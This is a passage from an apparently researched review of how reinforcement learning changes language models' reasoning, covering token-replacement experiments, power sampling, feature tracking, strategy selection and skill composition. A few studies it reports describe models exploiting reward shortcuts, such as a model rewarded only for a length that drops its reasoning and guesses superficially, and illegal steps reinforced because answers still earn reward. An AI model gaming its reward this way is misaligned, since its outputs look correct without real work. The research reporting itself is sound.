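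This agrees with the near-zero recovery for the same model in the table, since steering cannot produce a behaviour that the base model has not linked to the signal. The evidence comes from one pair of models, and the measure is a count of two words. Random noise also made the reasoning model write "wait" somewhat more often. The direction was present in much of the text, even where no backtracking followed, so Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking.

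### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

The 90.5% figure comes from a simpler method, which Zhang and colleagues call RL-Replace. The base model and the RL-trained model each rank the possible next tokens for the same text. If their top choices differ, RL-Replace uses the trained model's choice. Otherwise, it samples from the base model. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens.

The high recovery follows partly from the rule itself. If the base model always wrote its top choice instead of sampling, every token would be the trained model's top choice, and the two texts would be identical. This would hold for any two models, however different. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) ran this version in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* and report that it matched the trained model's accuracy exactly on all four pairs, as the rule guarantees. The experiments do establish how seldom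 the models disagree and what the disagreements look like.

On text written by the base model, Akgül and colleagues found that the base and trained models had different top choices at 1–4% of positions. At those positions, the trained model's choice was nearly always among the base model's top five, with an average rank just below second. The disagreements clustered where the base model was uncertain. They also inserted the trained model's choice wherever the base model's uncertainty passed a threshold, without using the trained model to find those places. This matched the trained model's accuracy on one pair of models and came close on another.

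Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, found larger and earlier differences in a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The base and reasoning versions disagreed mainly on about 8% of tokens, many of them planning words near the start.

Answers under RL-Replace averaged 6,217 tokens, so a 4% share means the trained model intervened about 250 times per answer. These interventions changed the course of the text, and without them the base model's answers averaged 3,248 tokens, about half as long.

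Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times in a row. About three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Pause words such as "Wait", the opening word and the prefix "Re" made up 2.6%. Numbers made up another 2.2%, about five per answer. In one geometry problem, for example, the base model would have written that a length was 0, and the trained model's token changed it to 6. In these cases the trained model supplied the content of a step, which does not fit the idea that it only decides when to take one.

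One replacement, in an answer to a 2025 AIME problem, fits that idea well. The problem asks how many pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives one family of 67 pairs and another of 51. The pair (0, 0) belongs to both, so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. In 16 attempts each, the base model never found it, the trained model found it 15 times and RL-Replace 10 times. In one RL-Replace answer, the text had just reached a total of 118 and the base model was about to start a new section, but the trained model's token, "Wait", was used instead. The base model then wrote most of the check itself, found the overlap and corrected the total. Counting (0, 0) twice is the same error as counting 77 twice in the puzzle about numbers containing a 7.

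Raising a doubt does not always help. In another problem, which neither model nor RL-Replace ever solved, the generated text assumed that the diagonals of a rhombus lay along the axes. The trained model's "Wait" led to a correct objection that nothing in the problem required this, but the text kept the assumption and reached a wrong answer.

Borrowing tokens also preserved more of the base model's variety. After 256 attempts per problem, the trained model had lost its lead over the base model (61.4% against 61.6%), as in the experiments of Yue and colleagues. RL-Replace solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is statistically reliable, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model's better choices therefore do not seem to require the loss of coverage seen after RL.

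### "Alright" and "Wait"

Every answer that RL-Replace generated on the AIME problems began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to start with that word and then let it generate the rest without intervention, accuracy rose from 10.00% to 13.23%, which is 35% of the gain from RL.

Forcing "Alright" may help partly by moving the base model into text that looks like someone working on a problem. On 43% of the answers, the model's preferred first token was "Assistant", as though it were still writing out the layout of a conversation. Forcing "Alright, I" gave 11.61%, only about half the improvement from "Alright" alone, so the effect either depends heavily on the exact wording or partly reflects chance.

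The trained model's later choices contributed more, adding another 5.2 percentage points, or 56% of the gain. A control kept the same opening and the same places of disagreement but used the base model's own top choice at those places. It reached 14.74%, against 18.44% with the trained model's choices, so making the base model choose more decisively was not enough to match the trained model's choices.

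Fixed rules for inserting "Wait" lowered accuracy. One rule, based on where the two models tended to differ, inserted the word whenever the base model started a new section straight after a formula, and accuracy fell to 4.48%. Another inserted it whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, which gave 6.25%. All 282 answers that received six or more insertions under this second rule were wrong, although the trained model itself writes "Wait" almost six times per answer. Interrupting an argument that is going well evidently does more harm than missing a few chances to check. A learned rule might do better than these crude ones.

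### Sampling more sharply

Perhaps the trained model only picks the base model's likely answers more often and its unlikely ones less. Power sampling tests this without any training. It raises the base model's probability of each complete answer to some power, usually 4, and samples from the result.

Suppose a model can open an answer in two ways. Opening A leads to one solution with probability 0.4, and opening B leads to two solutions with probability 0.3 each. Ordinary sampling chooses B 60% of the time. Sampling at a low temperature sharpens each choice separately, so B gets a weight of 0.6⁴ and A gets 0.4⁴, and B is chosen 84% of the time. Power sampling sharpens the probabilities of whole answers. A gets 0.4⁴, or 0.0256, and B gets 2 × 0.3⁴, or 0.0162, so A is chosen 61% of the time. Power sampling favours openings that lead to at least one very likely solution.

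Exact power sampling would require listing every possible answer, so *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) approximates it by repeated revision. The program writes a block of text, goes back to a random point, rewrites from there, and keeps either the new version or the old one depending on how probable each is under the base model. This generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. On 500 MATH problems, it raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 49.6% to 74.8%. A version trained by GRPO scored 78.5%, so power sampling recovered 87% of the gain from training. On a programming test, power sampling did slightly better than the GRPO model, which had trained only on mathematics.

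Much of this came from the choice of baseline. Low-temperature sampling alone, which takes no extra compute, reached 69.0%, recovering 67% of the gain. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on the MATH problems against a moderately low-temperature baseline, power sampling recovered only 18–27% of the gain from RL on three pairs of models. On the AIME it gave no consistent gain. The share of AIME answers without a conclusion rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that looks for probable text can get stuck in it.

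Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, also found that existing samplers do not reach their target distribution in any realistic amount of computation. A simpler method, which generates several answers in parallel and periodically keeps the most probable ones, gave most of the same benefit. When they fitted a model much more closely to the target distribution, the improvements were erratic. So a base model's most probable answers are often better than its typical ones on moderately hard problems, but on AIME problems the trained model's advantage comes from preferences that the base model does not have.

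### Following features through training

The rebuilding experiments compare two finished models, whereas *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) follows one model through training. The team saved 13 copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at intervals during GRPO. They trained a single autoencoder on activations from all the copies, so a given feature means the same thing at every stage. Separate autoencoders would have learned separate dictionaries, which are hard to compare. The starting model was an assistant model that had already been through ordinary fine-tuning.

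The changes were small, gradual and concentrated near the output. The features that grew responded to arithmetic signs, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps. Features for the people, objects and units in a problem shrank. About 86% of the growth happened in the first 50 training steps.

Most of the early gain came from how the model presented its answers. Du and colleagues scored each answer strictly, requiring the markers needed to earn the reward, and leniently, accepting a correct answer in any form. The table shows the effects of RL and of adding the directions of the strengthened features to the starting model.

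| | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with the right markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model, steered | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The abstract reports about 80% recovery from steering, but these figures give 114% on strict accuracy. Either way, the steering mostly restored the habit of marking the answer. The differences in lenient accuracy are within the margin of error. The same pattern held for transfer, where training on GSM8K raised strict accuracy on MATH problems by 13 points and lenient accuracy by only 3.

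Longer training produced a gain that can't come from formatting. The run had seemed to level off because the size of each update was shrinking on a schedule. When Du and colleagues continued for another 2,000 steps with updates of constant size, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. This gain of about 11 points is much smaller than the 36-point rise in strict accuracy, and it accumulated slowly after the formatting had settled.

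They also found a set of features that matters for arithmetic. Switching it off in the trained model lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2% and on MATH from 20.8% to 11.7%, but barely affected tests of logic and general knowledge. So part of what RL strengthened was useful for arithmetic in particular. The base model has these features too, but they fade as it writes, whereas they stay active in the trained model. Forcing them on in the base model recovered only 6 points of the gain of about 34.

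In a further control, putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised the untrained model's score on GSM8K, an easy test, from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% that RL reached. On MATH, examples recovered only about a third of RL's gain. Venhoff and colleagues gave the trained models the question and an instruction to reason step by step, but gave the base model and the hybrid only the question. A better prompt might therefore have closed some of the gap that the hybrid closed on GSM8K.

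### Is knowing when to act a general procedure?

If RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps that its base model already had, that doesn't necessarily support the many-heuristics view. A procedure consists of steps and a rule for ordering them, and the rule is often what makes the procedure general. In column subtraction, for example, the rule includes when to borrow.

Whether the timing of a doubt reflects a heuristic depends on what triggers it. A doubt triggered by the words "at least one" would be a heuristic, while one triggered by overlapping groups would also catch the double counting in the hospital's statistics. Both could appear in a trace as the same "Wait".

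The failure of the fixed rules is evidence against the simplest version of the many-heuristics view, in which a surface cue such as a heading after a formula is enough, but it does not rule out a large collection of finer cues. Across all the AIME answers, Zhang and colleagues counted 83,710 different pairs of base-model token and replacement, and the 100 most common pairs accounted for only 17% of all replacements. Either one general habit expressed in many contexts or thousands of narrow rules could produce such a list.

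The small amount of training needed is perhaps the best argument that the model learns a few broad habits. Akgül and colleagues devised a method without RL that collects a few hundred of the base model's own attempts at some tens of problems. Where the base model was unsure, the method favours the tokens that led to right answers over those that led to wrong ones. They report that it matches or exceeds full RL on six mathematics tests. Some tens of problems are too few to teach a separate rule for each kind of problem in those tests. This fits the earlier estimate, from Ord's figures, of how little information the checker's verdicts carry. The habits might still help only in mathematics.

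An experiment that learned the timing from mathematics and applied it to liar puzzles or medical cases would be more direct. Venhoff and colleagues moved towards this by drawing their kinds of step from questions on many subjects, but the resulting categories leaned towards numerical work. They say this makes tests outside mathematics difficult, and they ran none.

### A trained model watching every token

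In both constructions the trained model processes the whole text and evaluates every token. A weak chess player would play far better if a grandmaster checked every move and corrected one in 25. That 4% would measure how often they disagreed, not how much more the grandmaster knew, and knowing where to disagree may take most of the skill.

Venhoff and colleagues argue that their hybrid is immune to this because a handful of vectors applied to a few tokens cannot carry enough information to pass on an answer. But a 500-token solution with 12% of its tokens steered has 60 steered positions. If each involves a choice among 15 kinds of step, the choices could carry up to 60 × log₂ 15, or about 230 bits, and an AIME answer needs only 10. The hybrid is very unlikely to pass answers this way, but sparsity alone does not rule it out.

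A more ordinary leak seems likely. If RL made the model better at arithmetic, it would disagree with the base model exactly where the base model was about to write a wrong number. The hybrid would then label the step as a calculation and push the base model away from its first choice. Since the trained model's choice is usually the base model's second or third, the push would often produce the right number. This would be counted as a gain from timing, although the trained model had supplied the result. Calculation was among the most frequently triggered kinds of step, so this may account for a good part of the recovery. To rule it out, the component that decides when to intervene would have to be trained on the base model's activations alone.

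Results obtained without a trained model are mixed. Zhang and colleagues used the base model's own confidence to predict, with high accuracy, where the base and trained models would differ most, but none of their rules could choose the right token at those points. In their account, the base model already contains the information about where a decision is needed, and training adds which option to choose. The best reply to the objection is the RL-free method of Akgül and colleagues, which learned useful choices from the base model's own successes and failures, with an answer key as the only outside help.

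### Small models and school mathematics

Like the coverage experiments, these experiments used short RL runs and models of at most 32 billion parameters, and they tested mostly mathematics. The AIME model of Zhang and colleagues learned from about 471,000 answers, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's total. It gained 9 points, while R1-Zero gained 62 on the 2024 AIME. A few borrowed habits could plausibly explain a 9-point gain, but it is much less obvious that they would explain a 62-point gain.

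Venhoff and colleagues' results give some reason to expect a difference. On word problems, where a prompt with examples may do nearly as well, the hybrids recovered 71–94% of the gain from RL at every size. On the harder MATH problems, recovery was 83–107% for the two smallest models but only 49–60% for the two largest. The 32-billion-parameter hybrid solved about 81% of those problems and the trained model about 96%, so about 15 points of accuracy came from something other than the steering vectors and the trained model's timing.

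## Late 2025 and 2026: does training choose among strategies or build new ones?

A strategy is the overall approach to a solution, such as searching every case or reducing the question to an equation. The rebuilding experiments compared models one token or one sentence at a time, so they show little about how training affects strategy. From late 2025, several groups studied whole strategies. Some found that RL mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already had. Others used small artificial settings in which they knew every step the model had learned before RL. They found that RL combined those steps into solutions the starting model never produced.

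### Fewer strategies per question

Cheng and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, compared Qwen3-14B-Base with a version they had trained on mathematics. For each of 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming, they sampled 16 answers from each model. A language model described the strategy behind each answer and grouped the descriptions for each question. The descriptions did not show which model had written the answer or whether it was correct. Slips and differences in notation did not count as different strategies.

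The base model used 3.24 strategies per question on average, and the trained model used 2.66. One programming question asks for the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least x places apart in a list. Eight of the base model's answers used binary search on a sorted list, six compared every pair, and two sorted the positions by value. All 16 of the trained model's answers used binary search.

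Of the trained model's 3,840 answers, 487 (12.7%) followed a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. A second batch of base answers would also contain some strategies missing from the first, but Cheng and colleagues do not report how many. If one strategy per question typically appeared only once in the first batch, about one in 16 new base answers (6%) would use an unseen strategy, so sampling alone would account for about half of the 12.7%.

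### A mathematical model of choosing

Cheng and colleagues explain their results with a two-stage model, in which the language model first picks a strategy from a fixed library and then carries it out. RL can improve both stages, but they explain transfer mainly through the choice of strategy.

Training favours the strategies that solve the training problems. To find out which ones it favours on a new task, the theory adds up, for each strategy, how similar the new task is to each training problem that the strategy solves. The strategies with the highest total survive, and the others disappear. The survivors keep their old proportions, so if the base model used A more often than B, the trained model does too. If S is the set of survivors, the chance of picking a strategy that works on the new task is:

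(base probability of strategies that are in S and work) / (base probability of S)

Suppose the base model picks strategy A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2, and always carries them out correctly. On the new task, only B and C work.

| Strategies left after training | New probabilities of A, B and C | Success on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| All three (base model) | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 |
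| A and B | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 0.375 |
| B and C | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 1 |
| A only | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

If training favours B and C, the model improves at a task it never practised (transfer), but if it favours A, the model loses an ability it had (forgetting). In both cases, RL has only changed the odds of strategies the model already had. How similar two tasks are depends on the model's internal representations, so the same training problems can help one model and harm another.

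The theory also predicts that imitation causes more forgetting than RL. Suppose A and B both solve every training problem, but the teacher's solutions always use A. RL rewards both and leaves a success rate of 0.375, whereas SFT leaves only A and the rate falls to 0. In the experiments, SFT on mathematics made Gemma worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics and Qwen worse on ten.

The same calculation explains why coverage sometimes grows and sometimes shrinks. If the base model uses the only working strategy once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. If RL removes useless strategies that took up 90% of the base model's attempts, the working one becomes ten times as common, and success within 1,024 attempts is almost certain. If RL removes the working strategy, coverage of that problem falls to zero.

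The tests on real tasks match this only loosely. RL on mathematics lowered Qwen's score on a test of using software tools from 30.9% to 22.7% and raised Gemma's from 43.3% to 52.6%. One task requires the model to request five facts about axolotls with a single tool call. Qwen's base model did this correctly. The trained model made the same call, but then wrote an imaginary continuation of the exchange and called the tool again, which counted as an error. This looks more like a change in when the model stops than a change in strategy.

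Qwen's base model scored 54.3% on a planning test where Huan and colleagues had measured 10.7%, and RL on mathematics raised its score to 66.1%. This supports the suspicion that the large gain they reported came mostly from answer format.

The theory assumes a fixed library of strategies and training that runs until the disfavoured ones vanish. Because the first assumption rules out new strategies, the theory can show that choosing among existing strategies could produce these patterns, but not that RL never builds new ones. The fall from 3.24 strategies to 2.66 suggests that real training stops well before the disfavoured ones vanish.

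### A good strategy dropped on harder problems

A model that learns to choose strategies well on its training problems may not choose well on others. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on equations in which the model is given a function's code and one of its outputs, and has to find two inputs that produce that output.

Suppose the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, and the task is to find an input that produces 314. The first digit must be 3 or 8, the second 1 or 6, and the third 4 or 9, so 314 and 819 are both correct. Pang and Wang call working backwards like this derivation. The alternative, which they call enumeration, is to guess whole strings and test them. One three-digit string in 125 is correct here, but for a ten-digit output only one string in about 10 million is.

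After RL, the model solved about 90% of problems with new functions at the training difficulty and used derivation in 85% of its answers. On three harder sets of problems, it used derivation less than half the time. Most of its failures came from guessing until it ran out of tokens. When the input and output could differ in length, which never happened in training, accuracy fell to 6%.

The model could still work backwards, and it had not cheated during training. A further test suggests that it chose its strategy too early. Pang and Wang trained a simple classifier to predict the eventual strategy from the model's internal activations. The classifier did better than chance at the start of the trace, before the model had written anything about the function.

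To fix this, Pang and Wang replaced half the training problems with problems that had exactly one solution. These were not clearly harder, and they looked less like the test problems, which asked for several solutions. Yet the model used derivation almost twice as often on the harder sets and scored much better. They argue that a single correct answer makes guessing less likely to succeed, so RL gives more credit to derivation. The classifier could then predict the strategy only after the model had analysed the function. A higher share of single-solution problems produced even more derivation but lower accuracy, because the model got less practice at producing several answers and made arithmetic errors.

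In this experiment, RL taught the model when to use a strategy, as the middle position holds, but what it learned at first depended on problems looking familiar. Choosing when to use a strategy can itself rely on a heuristic, and a modest change in the training problems made this one apply more broadly.

### Joining two skills

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the clearest early claim that RL can teach models new skills by composing old ones. The models first learned individual functions on strings of letters, without any examples of two functions combined. For example, if g doubles every letter and f reverses a string, combining them turns "abc" into "aabbcc" and then into "ccbbaa". RL then taught the models to combine functions in ways they had not practised, and the ability carried over to new settings. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) draws the lesson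 for coverage tests that a base model may have all the parts RL needs to solve a problem even if it never solves that problem in any number of samples.

Other papers have found that RL does not always combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned separate kinds of calculation and then had to chain them, passing each result to the next step. RL extended the skill to chains of three to five calculations when the fine-tuning examples included chains of two, but it produced no improvement when they included no chains, even though the model could do every calculation separately. *OMEGA* (2025) found a similar failure in mathematics: after RL, models often scored above 69% on each of two skills but still failed when a problem needed both.

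Models seem to get better at combining skills by practicing combinations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training on combined tasks because the gains carry back to the individual skills, whereas training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) used linked pairs of training problems, in which solving one required the answer to the other. Compared with RL on ordinary problems, this raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model. Yuan and colleagues may have succeeded without examples because their starting models had been pre-trained on vast amounts of text in which people combine steps. If so, the models had already learned to compose to some degree before RL began.

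Some combinations are also harder to learn than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents solutions to the number game Countdown as trees. A balanced solution such as (30 − 25) × (3 + 4) combines two separate calculations, while 30 − (25 − (3 × 4)) nests each calculation inside the next. Models learned the balanced shapes first and stayed unreliable on the ones nested to the right. They did solve puzzles with more numbers than in training and with new tree shapes, but a general rule for combining parts should not depend so much on the shape.

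### An artificial language with a word limit

Azwar Abdulsalam, Nishil Patel and Andrew Saxe of University College London removed the doubt about pre-training by creating all of the data themselves. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, they invented a language of 20 symbols with rules that replace a symbol with a short string. For example, a can become qs, q can become nd, and s can become iq. Applying a rule forwards is an expansion, and applying it backwards is a contraction. They trained a small transformer from scratch on random chains of single expansions and contractions.

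Each RL puzzle started as one symbol that was expanded many times into a string. The model had to contract the string back to that symbol, and earned a reward if its answer had the right format and ended in the symbol. Each line of the answer gave the string before the step, the rule and the string after it. The model could write only 256 tokens, so a solution made of single contractions did not fit on harder puzzles.

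The table shows three ways to solve the small puzzle "ndiq", whose answer is a. All are correct, but two are shorter.

| Method | Steps written | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Single contractions | ndiq → qiq, qiq → qs, qs → a | 3 |
| With a parallel contraction | ndiq → qs, qs → a | 2 |
| With a macro contraction | ndiq → qiq, qiq → a | 2 |

The parallel contraction can replace nd by q and iq by s at the same time because the two pieces do not overlap. The macro contraction combines two dependent steps. It turns iq into s, which creates qs, and then turns qs into a without writing the intermediate string. Pre-training contained only single steps.

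Given 1,024 attempts per puzzle, the pre-trained model solved 62.5% of the puzzles that fitted the limit, 18.8% of those one step too long, 6.3% of those two steps too long, and none at the two hardest levels. Each level had only 16 puzzles, but the model failed over 32,000 attempts on the hardest two, so its average success rate there was probably below one in 10,000. After RL, it solved puzzles at both levels within 16 attempts, although the RL had not included any that hard.

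The researchers knew all the rules, so they could classify every step the model wrote. Early in RL, successful answers used mostly single contractions. Macros became more common from about 5,000 training steps and overtook single contractions by about 12,500, while parallel contractions spread later. By the end, most of the macros in the model's answers were ones it had used at earlier stages, so it was reusing shortcuts rather than inventing a new one each time.

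Pre-training still limited what RL could build. When the researchers made contractions rarer in the pre-training chains, the model never reliably learned to use macros. It also failed to do so in a control where contractions were as common as in a successful run but scattered, so that fewer followed one another. Evidently the model had to practise several contractions in a row before RL could compress them.

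### Why imitation copies bad shortcuts

A model that skips steps can make illegal ones, such as replacing a string with a symbol that no sequence of rules allows. The reward did not depend on whether each step was legal, so an answer with an illegal step could still earn it by ending in the right symbol. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared RL with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model generates answers and then trains to imitate the ones that earned the reward. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but levelled off. It found some valid macros but produced many more illegal steps than RL did.

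The reason is that GRPO learns from failures as well as successes. Suppose the model writes four answers to a puzzle, and two are right. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. An illegal step appears in one right answer, where it happens to do no harm, and in both wrong ones. Its total is 1 − 2 = −1, so RL makes it rarer. A valid macro appears in both right answers and one wrong one, which gives 2 − 1 = +1, so it becomes more common. In general, the sign depends on:

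(share of right answers that contain the step) − (share of wrong answers that contain it)

Rejection fine-tuning discards the wrong answers, so it reinforces the illegal step along with everything else in the right answer that contained it.

With unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods would push the model in the same direction, which may be why imitation does so well early on. They diverge when a model trains repeatedly on small batches.

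### The same test in a pre-trained model

The puzzles in the invented language cannot show whether a macro is more than a memorised string, because "qiq" always looks the same. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which Qwen3-4B simplified logical circuits such as A ⊕ (B ⊕ B), where ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is true". B ⊕ B is always false, so the whole expression equals A. A macro reaches A in one step, without first writing that B ⊕ B is false.

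The researchers gave the logical operations meaningless names so the model could not use what it knew about them. They taught it by SFT to remove one operation at a time, then ran RL with a limit of 128 tokens. Before RL, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted the limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at the four longer levels. These counts include only solutions in which every step was valid. Every success on a longer circuit used at least one macro.

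The next table shows which simplifications the model used correctly. X and Y can be any expression, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". None of these simplifications appeared in SFT.

| Simplification | Needed during RL? | Applied correctly |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) becomes X | Yes | 20 of 20 circuits |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) becomes X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) becomes X | No | 7 of 9 |
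| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X becomes X | No | 0 of 11 |

The variables had different names in every circuit, so the model had learned operations rather than strings. It also extended them to the third simplification, which RL had never required. Each of the first three simplifications involves a part that is always true or always false, which the model could drop. The model never found the fourth, in which no part is constant and the expression equals X for a different reason.

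### Right answers without the method

RL does not always build valid steps, even on problems with a standard method. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two such problems and tested it on lists of lengths not used in training.

One was activity scheduling, in which the model has to fit as many activities as possible into a day without overlaps. The standard method is to sort the activities by finishing time and take each one that starts after the last chosen one ends. In one example, the activities run from 4:48 to 6:14, 6:09 to 7:24, 7:13 to 8:23, 7:29 to 9:28 and 8:24 to 10:18. The method selects the first, third and fifth.

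RL that rewarded only the number of activities also improved the schedules. The share of test problems for which the model found the exact schedule at least once in 256 attempts rose from 14% to 64%. Rewarding the exact schedule made the model even more consistent. Its answers often began with a list that it presented as sorted, but the list was in exactly the right order only about 2% of the time. That measure is strict, because one misplaced activity counts as a failure even if it doesn't affect the schedule. But on average, only about half of the activities were in the right order relative to one another. The model must have found many of its schedules some other way, and the sorted list contributed little.

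The other problem was to find the longest increasing subsequence, which is the longest rising sequence that can be left after deleting numbers from a list. In 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, it is 335, 452, 606. When the reward depended only on the length, which is 3 here, the model stopped writing out its reasoning within a few updates. It got better at stating the length but remained poor at naming the numbers. A statistical model could then predict its answers well from features of the list, such as how often the numbers rise, but could not predict the untrained model's answers at all. Alam and Rastogi take this as a sign that the trained model used superficial heuristics.

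The prediction test is weaker evidence than it looks. Some of the features come from a standard algorithm for the problem, so they would also predict the answers of a model that was always correct. The missing reasoning and the wrong subsequences are more convincing. A small whole number is easy to estimate, so rewarding the number alone was enough to reinforce estimating. When the reward required the exact subsequence, the model's most common answer was exactly right on about 42% of the test problems, up from 8%.

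### Several approaches in one trace

A model could also build new solutions by combining whole approaches. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, using approaches from George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*, such as working backwards and splitting a problem into simpler ones. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write several correct solutions to each of about 7,100 school word problems, with a different approach for each solution. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions before running RL.

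Each fine-tuning example followed one approach. After fine-tuning on 16 approaches per problem, the model produced one trace for each of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, and 7 of them (23.3%) used more than one approach. After RL, 17 did (56.7%). Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but a language model labelled the traces, and longer traces have more room for several approaches. Before RL, the model solved only about 2% of these problems per attempt, so most of the traces probably ended in wrong answers. The traces are evidence that RL made the model combine approaches, but not that the combinations worked.

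The scores are better evidence that variety helps. Across six mathematics tests, the model trained on 16 approaches solved 48.1% of problems within 64 attempts after RL, compared with 44.2% for a model that had RL only. With the total number of examples fixed, 16 approaches to each of 463 problems worked better than one solution to each of 7,408 problems. Training on solutions with wrong answers gave worse results than RL alone, but in Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown experiments such solutions had worked as well as correct ones. Perhaps a model can learn a habit such as checking even from a failed attempt, but learns to apply an approach badly from examples where it leads to a wrong answer.

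The fine-tuned models also did better at reasoning about written stories. On questions about assigning people to tasks, they scored about 39%, compared with 23% after RL alone. These questions have three options, so the score rose from below chance to slightly above it.

### A library of shortcuts or a general procedure

The macros in the circuit experiment are broader than the heuristics in the arithmetic study by Nikankin and colleagues, where a neuron responds to results between 150 and 180. The macros work with any variables, and the model extended one of them to a new case. But its failure on (X ∧ Y) ∨ X suggests that it had not learned to simplify circuits in general. A general method, checking every combination of true and false, would have found all four simplifications. Here it shows that the expression is true when X is true and false when X is false, whatever Y is, so it always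 equals X. But the 128-token limit left little room for such a check, so the model may have had no chance to learn it.

The many-heuristics view therefore describes the learned shortcuts fairly well, as long as it allows for quite broad heuristics, but it describes how the model uses them less well. In the invented language, the model could already contract any string piece by piece until one symbol remained. Macros shortened this procedure but did not replace it. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare macros to the patterns that chess experts recognise and the lemmas that mathematicians reuse. A mathematician who has memorised many lemmas can still have general methods.

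The way the macros arose counts against a stronger claim. RL can reinforce only what the model writes, so each macro probably began as an accidentally skipped step that happened to be valid. Training chose among these accidents at each step, but in doing so it built whole solutions that the pre-trained model almost never produced. The general method of trying many shortcuts and keeping the ones that work was part of the training algorithm. The experiment doesn't show that the trained model could invent a macro for an unfamiliar language while solving a problem.

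Tests that require a new kind of solution suggest the same. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Qwen3-4B learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. After RL, it could handle harder versions of the training problems and combine skills it had learned separately, but it still scored near zero on problems with qualitatively different motion, such as special repeating paths. *OMEGA* likewise reports near-zero accuracy in most cases where a mathematics problem needed a new strategy.

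### How far toy settings carry

The artificial settings let researchers check every step, but they also create unusual pressure. The 256-token limit made most hard puzzles impossible without shortcuts, so RL rewarded brevity. R1-Zero could use far more tokens, and its answers grew longer. Leading models later needed fewer tokens for hard mathematics, which may partly reflect similar compression.

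The ordinary text used in pre-training is also much richer than random chains in a language of 20 symbols, so a large base model may already have strategies that the small transformer had to build. That would make choosing among strategies more important in large models. But the leading companies run RL for much longer, which gives a model more opportunities to find valid shortcuts and make them reliable.

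The circuit experiment is the closest link between the two because it used an ordinary pre-trained model. But the researchers hid the meaning of the operations and taught the model every basic step themselves, so they could tell which steps were new. Nobody can do that for a model trained on general mathematics.

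## July 2025 to December 2026: olympiad problems, open conjectures and simple failures

Researchers outside the leading companies cannot examine the inner workings of those companies' strongest models as they did with the small ones, so they have to rely mostly on what the models solve and what they get wrong. By the end of 2026, the successes included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in a form that a computer can check, and the failures included miscounting coffee mugs in a picture.

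### Five olympiad problems out of six

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students. A year earlier, Google DeepMind had reached silver-medal level with systems built specially for mathematics. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute rather than methods made for the contest. Olympiad solutions are proofs that can run to several pages and cannot be checked against an answer key. Wei said the work had required going beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards, but OpenAI did not explain how it had done this.

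"General-purpose" here describes the training method, which can still produce a collection of narrow skills. Vatter, in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, notes that both models solved the five easy-to-medium problems and failed on the very hard sixth. They tied for 27th place with 46 students, who had the same pattern of scores. In this contest, at least, the same problems were difficult for the models and for people.

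Vatter, a mathematics professor, has had a different experience with the consumer versions. They solve some problems that people need years of study to approach, yet frequently stumble on basic logic, a combination he doesn't see in his students. Such failures fit the many-heuristics view. But a model with a general method would also perform unevenly if its knowledge and perception were uneven, for example if it knew algebra thoroughly but interpreted images poorly.

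### Told not to give up

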